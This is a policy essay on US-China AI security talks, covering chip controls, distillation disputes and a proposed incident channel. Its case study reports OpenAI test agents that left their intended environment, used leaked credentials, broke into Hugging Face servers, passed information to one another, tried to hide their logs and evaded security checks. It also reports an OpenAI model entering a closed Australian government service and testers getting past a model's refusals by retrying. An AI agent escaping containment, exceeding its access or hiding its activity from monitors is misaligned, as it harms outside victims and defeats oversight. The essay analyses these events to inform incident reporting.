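Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that outsiders cannot find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it.

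Secrecy also complicates the exchange on testing that Bessent wants with China. American officials could not show Chinese officials the NSA's benchmark without revealing what it can detect, so they would probably have to rely on the centre's unclassified methods.

The government can also restrict models outside the voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the Trump administration will restrict an American model when the danger seems serious enough, even though the order rules out doing so through a standing licensing system.

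Washington's concern about an AI system's own behaviour is clearest when the government is buying the system. In a national security memorandum on 5 June, Trump told the agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The wording is close to the Chinese formula "safe, reliable and controllable". Officials from both countries could probably agree on those adjectives, but they would still have to agree on how to test for the qualities they describe.

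### Security as a lead over China

Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, has also made the strongest public case that technological leadership is a form of security. On 23 June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk with AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also argued that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was in the lead, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Chinese commentators drew the opposite conclusion from America's interest in talks.

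"There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said on 8 September, as reported in The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that the United States could not pause because China would not, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The Straits Times suggested he was partly addressing Americans who object to large data centres near their homes.

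Trump has since created an organisation based on the same idea. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high." But his group also has 120 days to study AI risks and how breaches and hacks are reported, so its report could give Trump reasons for restraint.

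A lead in AI can help protect a country, because a government whose companies have the best models can find flaws in its own software before an attacker does, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing was meant to show. But a lead over China does not protect anyone from an American system that misbehaves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, while the United States was ahead.

Both countries could suffer fewer cyberattacks at once, but only one can lead in AI. China's TC260 lists foreign obstacles to the country's AI development as a security risk, while Bessent treats China's catching up as a danger. By these definitions, each government becomes less secure when the other gets what it wants.

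### Bessent's two claims in November

According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also said that the presidents' understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

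Taken literally, the two claims are compatible. A rule about who approves an attack does not limit how capable a model may become, so American and Chinese laboratories could double their models' abilities without breaking it. Neither government wants any machine to start a war.

But armed forces also compete on speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Waiting for a person's approval takes time, so a government that suspected the other of skipping this step would be tempted to skip it too. An officer could also be technically involved in decisions while approving everything the software proposed. Liao warned that, without clear limits on which decisions must remain human, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure.

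Bessent's claim about the laboratories is a bigger obstacle to further agreements. If the best defence against a Chinese model is a more capable American one, any limit on American capability weakens that defence, and the same reasoning in Beijing would rule out a limit on Chinese capability. Limiting only specific capabilities could avoid this problem. A model does not need to be able to design a pathogen to protect a bank's network, so the United States could give up that ability without weakening its cyber defences. Separating dangerous capabilities from defensive ones is much harder within cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

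### Chips and rented computing power

American governments have given several reasons for keeping advanced chips from China. The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation, and tightened them a year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced. The rule would have controlled worldwide exports of chips and the parameters of some closed models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that officials now also cited biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and human rights abuses. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objected that the rule covered technology already in gaming computers and "would do nothing to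 enhance U.S. security".

Under the existing controls, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent time on them in another country. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power this way was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The interim rule of 16 November is meant to close the gap. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of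 "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work among linked data centres. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if an operator starts using them for a restricted customer. A Chinese company cannot avoid it by going through a middleman, because the rule covers customers that train models on the company's behalf, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Shipments of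 advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company.

The rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. The model's capabilities do not matter, except that commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. A Chinese laboratory could need a licence to train a large medical model abroad, while an American laboratory training a hacking tool in the same building would not. This makes sense if the aim is to keep China behind. It protects against misuse only indirectly, but it can still help because training the most dangerous models takes a great deal of computing power.

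The United States still lets Nvidia sell its second-tier chip, the H200, to Chinese customers under licence, and it considers applications under the new rule case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Bessent said in the CNBC interview that the Chinese had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". Selling China the second-best chip fits a policy of keeping a lead, since it earns Nvidia money without closing the gap.

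The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the Commerce Department had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. Congress had not passed the bill when the department issued the rule.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies can also learn from American models through distillation, without renting any chips. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

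On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the first session of the dialogue, three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, through millions of requests, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

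According to the advisory, the companies sent their requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies advised American companies to look for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspicious accounts. This advice could hinder cooperation on safety, because a Chinese researcher who tested an American model through an ordinary account could not be sure of getting its real answers.

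The agencies concluded that distillation was "threatening U.S. technological leadership". Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Bessent called distillation a "polite scientific word for steal" in testimony to a congressional committee, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

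Distillation may also spread dangerous capabilities, which would make it a problem even for people who don't care who leads in AI. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on output from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic made to bring some of Mythos's capabilities to the public, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. But the abilities the agencies list are mostly commercial, such as coding, mathematics, legal work and customer service. They are a reason to worry about competition, but only weak evidence that the Chinese companies copied anything that could cause mass harm.

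The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after the first versions of both Chinese models. DeepSeek may have used it for later updates, but the agencies' dates would still be wrong. The error does not disprove the general accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already made from their own observations.

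The advisory calls distillation a legitimate research technique and bases its complaint partly on breaches of the companies' terms of use. At least one American company has been accused of such breaches too. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget. If Washington wants Beijing to accept a rule against distillation, it will probably have to apply the same rule to American companies.

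### Containment

Chinese leaders see the American controls as part of a policy of containment (遏制). Xi used the word in March 2023, when he accused Western countries led by the United States of trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. TC260 makes a similar complaint more cautiously in its clause on export controls.

Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, accused Washington of militarising AI, NDTV Profit reported. He said China would never let any country achieve "AI dominance", and that its control of rare earths, the metals that electronics and weapons makers need, would help to prevent it. Gao does not speak for the government, but Beijing has used this leverage. On 22 June it placed ten American entities, including two rare-earth companies, under export controls, according to Guancha. It also barred 46 American companies from government procurement,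 in response to the Pentagon's decision to label Chinese technology companies as linked to the military.

The next day, in New York, Bessent warned of retaliation against anyone who tried to "weaponise supply chains", though China could accuse the United States of doing the same with chips.

American officials can point to the military purpose of the early controls and the continuing sale of H200s as evidence that they are not trying to stop China's development altogether. But Bessent and Andersen have both publicly described a narrowing gap with China as the danger, which makes it difficult to persuade Beijing that the controls are only about weapons. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be easier to distinguish from containment if it applied equally to every model, including American ones.

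### Whether to talk to China

Former officials have defended the talks with arguments that should appeal to people who distrust China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue "self-preservation". She argued that it lets Americans see what China is doing, where it is succeeding or failing, and what weaknesses they might exploit (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States, and they have a reason to say less if Americans describe the talks as a way to find weaknesses. American testers can also examine China's open-weight models without dialogue. They would gain most from information about Chinese companies' unreleased models, which Beijing has the most reason to protect.

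Bessent holds that the United States can compete with China and talk to it at the same time. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reported that in his New York speech on 10 November, he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. His department's part in the remote-access rule suggests that he does not think talks require the United States to relax its controls.

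Relations between Treasury and the Commerce Department are strained. WilmerHale read the announcement that Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule as a sign of a split over whether to issue it at all. Bessent had also voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down on 20 November. Neither man has publicly opposed the talks, but the dispute could still affect them because Treasury leads the dialogue while the government's civilian model testers work for Commerce. In October the White House planned to move three of the testing centre's senior officials to its own staff, and an official there blamed coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

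Leading Republicans in Congress want to make the controls harder to relax. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the remote-access rule. He and the chairmen of the foreign affairs and intelligence committees had already asked for four bills on chips and remote access to be included in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. Trump can change a departmental rule on his own, but he could not repeal a law as part of a deal with Xi. Some members of Congress want restraint at home instead. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

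The laboratories also disagree with parts of the administration. OpenAI wants the government to give the testing centre more resources, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, has cautioned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace the release of new models, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

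Bessent's main argument against a pause is that China would not pause either, but this applies only if the United States paused alone. If both countries kept to the same limit, neither would fall behind because of it, and his argument would be a reason to negotiate such a limit. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but an agreement between two governments would not need an international regulator.

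## What would count as an incident

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is the first practical test of whether American and Chinese ideas of AI security can support a common rule. For the channel to work, a company has to notice a problem and tell its government. Officials then have to decide whether the event is serious enough to report, contact the other government and get a useful response. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

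### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face because it might hold solutions to their test tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the platform's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

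| Date | Event | Who understood it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and some use other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool picks up agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff trace it to a test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down | The leaders of incident response do not realise how much the agents are communicating |
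| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous agent | It does not know whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, contacts Hugging Face and works out that its own agents were responsible | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Everyone |

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI has since conceded that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

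Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exploited one other company's service during the same tests. In June, an OpenAI model had entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public, also during an internal exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The Australian case did less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but it crossed a border and involved a government's computers.

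### From the company to its government

OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but noticed nothing until six days after the break-in ended. The developer of an open-weight model would usually have no such records, because other people run the copies. SecurityBrief UK reported that Hugging Face could not at first tell whether its attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. If it was an open-weight model, its developer would have had nothing to report.

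This is a particular problem for China, since almost all its models are open. Bessent believes that Beijing has only recently grasped the danger. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* quotes him as saying, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are." The first warning of an attack that uses such a model would probably have to come from the victim or from whoever owns the computers running the model.

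No federal law specifically requires an American company to tell the government about an incident it knows of, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing security problems, but not to reporting them. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report hacks and other incidents, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

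Most of the reporting triggers in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, depend on confirmed harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) points out that even the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. This exception might cover agents that evaded OpenAI's automated security checks, although lawyers could dispute whether it applies to an internal test.

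The EU's AI Act has a different gap. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted. American states used their general legal powers instead. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. Those powers may establish what happened, but they are too slow to serve as an alert.

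Chinese officials have more authority over companies. The country's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and the CAC has required safeguards against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as split between the CAC, the ministries for industry, planning and science, and other bodies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best specialists work in private research institutes that have no power to inspect a company's internal logs. The filing rules for chatbots do not cover models in private testing.

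Lee and Hedlin conclude that neither U.S. nor Chinese companies now supply the information an incident channel would need. Triolo told VOA that both governments would have to set up domestic reporting before they could agree on when to notify each other. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but want work on the channel to start now, because AI may advance too quickly for governments to wait. The two views can be reconciled if officials practise on incidents that companies have already made public while legislators and regulators set up reporting for those that companies would prefer to keep quiet.

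### Choosing a threshold

Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that any incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Her proposal is about who should be told, and it could be combined with either of the other two views.

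Elmgren and Koh, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, would limit the channel to sudden events. An event would count only if an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangered life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Gomez and colleagues propose alerting other countries when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when its parameters are stolen, or when its developer loses control of it, even before anyone has confirmed harm.

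The table applies these tests to the two OpenAI cases, supposing that the victims had been a Chinese company and a Chinese government agency.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | No |
| Danger to life or property needing a large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Doubtful | No |
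| Loss of the developer's control (Gomez and colleagues) | Probably | Possibly |
| Effects on nuclear command or similar infrastructure (Sisson) | No | No |

A threshold based on harm would therefore miss the best-known AI incident of the year. California's law has the same weakness at its upper end, where the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and people would learn of an event that large without a hotline.

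Triolo's test would apply much earlier. It would have covered agents' use of leaked credentials on 26 May, if OpenAI had spotted it. But companies are deploying agents across the internet, and a rule covering every unauthorised login could give officials too many trivial reports to handle. American agencies also already accuse Chinese companies of using disguised accounts to distil American models, and someone in Washington would be tempted to report that through the channel too. Restricting the rule to agents acting without their operator's instructions would keep that dispute out.

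Public health rules show how to require early reports while limiting them to serious events. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, because waiting for deaths would leave others less time to act. Gomez and colleagues copy this approach with a short list of triggers that don't require confirmed harm. They give less urgent events a lower grade, "alert", which calls for sharing information but not for a coordinated international response.

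They also group incidents with a common cause, as the EU's rules for banks do. OpenAI's warnings in May and June might each have looked too small to report, but together they showed agents repeatedly finding ways out of their environment and passing information to one another.

The criteria gave mixed results when tested on ten incidents, mostly drawn from real cases. They escalated a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign but gave a case of misaligned behaviour by an autonomous agent only an "alert", which is why the table lists Hugging Face as "probably". They discarded an alleged plot to make ricin, a poison, even though terrorist misuse is one of the dangers that brought Washington to the talks. A US-China list would need a separate category for attempted mass-casualty attacks, including those that the police stop in time.

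The banking rules show that officials can set usable numerical thresholds for mainly economic harm. Their measures include whether an incident affects more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours, reaches at least two EU countries or costs more than €100,000. Negotiators would have to choose other figures for AI, but a hospital or power company could tell within a day whether it had passed them. In September Bessent used "national security" to describe the incidents he had in mind, but an official on night duty would find that term much harder to apply.

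The word "security" would also cover the subjects on which Beijing and Washington disagree most. China's security minister has warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability, and TC260 counts illegal content as a risk. A Chinese official could therefore report an American chatbot for spreading banned political material. Limiting reportable incidents to those involving break-ins, dangerous weapons or physical damage would exclude such a complaint, and neither government would have to change its definition of AI security.

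### If the victim had been Chinese

The break-in fits both governments' definitions, so they could have agreed that it was an AI security incident. TC260's framework describes models that escape a test environment and enter real systems, and American officials put cyberattacks at the top of their list.

Timing would have been the difficulty, because Washington could not have identified the attacker before 20 July, when OpenAI itself did not yet know. By then the break-in had been over for a week, and the victim had announced it four days earlier. A Chinese victim would meanwhile have known that an autonomous agent had entered its servers, and its investigators might well have suspected an American intelligence agency. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misreading in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argued that the two countries lack shared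 criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond.

A line that carried questions as well as warnings would have been more useful here. Chinese officials could have described the attack on 16 July and asked whether an American laboratory recognised it. Only a few companies in the United States could have built the agents, and the government's testing centre already has working agreements with leading laboratories. OpenAI might have searched its logs three days sooner. Bessent has spoken of each government reporting incidents involving its own models, which would not necessarily cover such a request.

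Even a short notice would have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI had an unreleased model able to break into a well-defended company, and that its containment had failed. A longer one might have named the software flaw that let the agents out. If the software's maker had not yet fixed the flaw, Chinese hackers could have used it against the maker's other customers. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry only factual, technical information, and leave accusations and intelligence to other forums. A first message could list the affected systems, the time of the attack, the credentials to change and whether the agents were still active, without explaining how they got in.

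American officials would have lost little by sending that much, because OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and published a 37-page report in August. China's government might be less willing to reveal that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an unreleased model, especially if the laboratory had not said so publicly.

The recipient's duties are even less clear than the sender's. At a minimum, the recipient could confirm receipt of the message, change the exposed credentials and report whether the activity had stopped. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, also proposes that officials review each incident together afterwards. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with an American frontier model, but its guardrails blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight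 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune (2026).

### Accidents that look like attacks

Sisson divides incidents into two kinds: accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks using AI. The victim may be unable to tell which it is facing. A spy would falsify logs to hide their activity, and VOA reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide theirs the same way.

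After OpenAI acknowledged its models' role in the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He was dealing with a company in the same country and industry. A Chinese minister who received the same explanation from Washington would have to consider that the United States might be disguising an operation as an accident. American officials would have to consider the same about an explanation from Beijing, since they already suspect it of knowing about the distillation campaigns.

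An admission is easier to believe if it comes before the victim has found the intruder and if the victim can check the details against its own records. Independent investigators also help. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their review left out the warnings of May and June. Chinese investigators would have wanted to know why nobody stopped the agents then.

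Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by states from the channel. The exclusion is sensible, because a government that has ordered an attack will not report it and the victim will not want a technical conversation. But it does not help in the first few days, when neither side may know whether an attack belongs in the channel. A rule that using the channel is not an admission of guilt might let officials talk during that period. Attacks by criminals or terrorists should be easier to discuss, since both governments can blame someone else.

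### The record of earlier hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders could reach each other. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks (2026). In 1987 the two countries added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for exchanging notices, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, but Putin had no obligation to act on the warning.

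The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers. American and Soviet ships often shadowed each other, and a collision could have started a fight that neither government wanted. The navies agreed on how to behave at close quarters and met every year to review complaints. This agreement is probably the better model for AI, because leaders rarely need to speak to each other but officers and engineers can learn from every near miss. It also did not limit how many ships either navy could build.

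Washington and Beijing have a worse record of communicating with each other in a crisis. Calls on their hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. Elmgren and Koh add that China left the separate defence line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. The Belgrade bombing is the most worrying precedent because Beijing did not accept Washington's explanation that it was a mistake.

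In these cases the equipment was available, but Chinese leaders had political reasons not to answer. Elmgren and Koh therefore prefer civilian hosts, such as the State Department with support from the American testing centre, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry with the CAC. They also want routine exchanges between emergencies, so that the people at each end know each other and a call does not seem alarming. Speed is another reason for a new line, since calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice.

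Because trade negotiators are in charge of the AI talks, a tariff dispute could stop communication on the new line, as the dispute over Taiwan did on the old one. Such disputes would be less likely to interrupt communication if technical staff had standing permission to send and answer notices than if ministers had to approve each message.

### The objection that a channel restrains nothing

A working channel would not stop a company from building or testing a dangerous model. OpenAI could have sent a prompt and accurate notice in July and resumed the same tests the next morning. War on the Rocks points out that the September arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement and does not change the balance of AI power. Critics can add that governments may present such talks as progress to avoid harder decisions. They can also object that either side can stop participating, as Russia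 did in 2023 when it ceased sharing military information under a European agreement.

Defenders of the channel mostly accept this. They call the channel a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their capabilities. McGuire, who wants real constraints on China's AI development, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, and that dialogue could still build some confidence. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that international rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also grew out of narrow, practical cooperation.

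The reply is fair, but the 1963 hotline did not by itself produce any limit on weapons. An incident channel could have a more direct effect inside each country, because a government can't send reliable notices until it makes its companies monitor their agents and report what they find. If OpenAI had been under such a duty in May, someone outside the company could have asked why the tests were still running.

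## Which capabilities could be restricted, and at what point

An incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. To prevent the harm, the two governments would have to agree on a limit and the point at which it applies. "Restricting a dangerous capability" can mean stopping a company from training a model, keeping it, publishing it or selling access to it, or stopping people from using it to do harm. A government could easily accept one of these rules and refuse the others.

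### From training to use

Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds unknown flaws in software, shows how much the choice of limit matters. A limit on training would have stopped Anthropic from making it. A limit on possession would have let the company keep it only under certain conditions, such as storing it where it would be hard to steal. A limit on release would have stopped Anthropic from publishing the model's parameters, or weights, but not from selling services based on it. A limit on access would have determined which customers could use those services. A limit on use would have left the model available to everyone and punished anyone who attacked a network with it.

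Governments and companies already set limits at several of these points. American chip controls affect training, though they target Chinese companies rather than dangerous models. Project Glasswing limited access, as would Bessent's stated aim in May of keeping models away from nonstate actors. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and then extend them to the rest of the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese negotiator would probably not consider that a joint rule.

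Trump has tended to prefer limits on how AI is used. Just before the September summit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026). The Department of Justice can charge hackers under existing law, but it cannot easily arrest a hacker in another country, and a prosecution would come too late to stop an epidemic.

Earlier limits prevent more harm but also block more beneficial uses. Preventing a model from being trained stops anyone from stealing or misusing it, but also from using it to repair software. Developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a limit on training must either use something they know beforehand, such as the amount of computing power, or require them to test the model during training and stop if it reaches a threshold. A computing limit would also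 stop harmless models, and a testing rule would work only if both governments trusted the tests.

Negotiators would have to decide whether a limit on possession binds governments as well as companies. If it covered only companies, an intelligence agency could keep a model that companies could not. Each side would also want to know what the other's laboratories held. Trump told reporters in September that he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead, CBS News reported.

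### Publishing the weights

Release is the hardest point at which to agree on a limit, because afterwards the developer cannot ban a user, take the model back or keep its safeguards in place. Sometimes attackers don't need to remove the safeguards. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

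AISI published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It estimated that V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, in skills such as finding flaws and cryptography, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older and V4-Pro matched one five months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when new, so the headline figure somewhat understates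 V4-Pro's lag. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no one defending them.

This gap gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to repair their software. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was an unusually large jump in ability, and AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat it. If the same gap did apply, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November. Trump's estimate of the American lead, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", was for AI in general.

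A limit on release could give defenders more time, but most of the burden would fall on China, since almost all Chinese models are open. Users elsewhere would also lose some benefits. AISI points out that they can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own needs and be sure the developer won't change or withdraw it. That last benefit matters to Beijing, which considers a foreign supplier's power to cut off software a security risk. Open-weight models are also cheap, including for attackers. AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the older Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

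A delay would be easier to accept than a ban. Under a delay, if a model crossed an agreed cyber threshold, its developer would give defenders in both countries access to it for several months before publishing the weights. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as the admission of Chinese defenders to programmes like Glasswing. Trump's remark about not opening up suggests he would refuse.

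### Help with biological and chemical weapons

A model could guide someone with little training through work that used to need a specialist. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Troubleshooting is probably the most worrying of these skills, because a protocol is of little use to an amateur who can't work out why the experiment keeps failing. But someone would still have to obtain the materials and do the work, so these results do not show how many more people could make a weapon.

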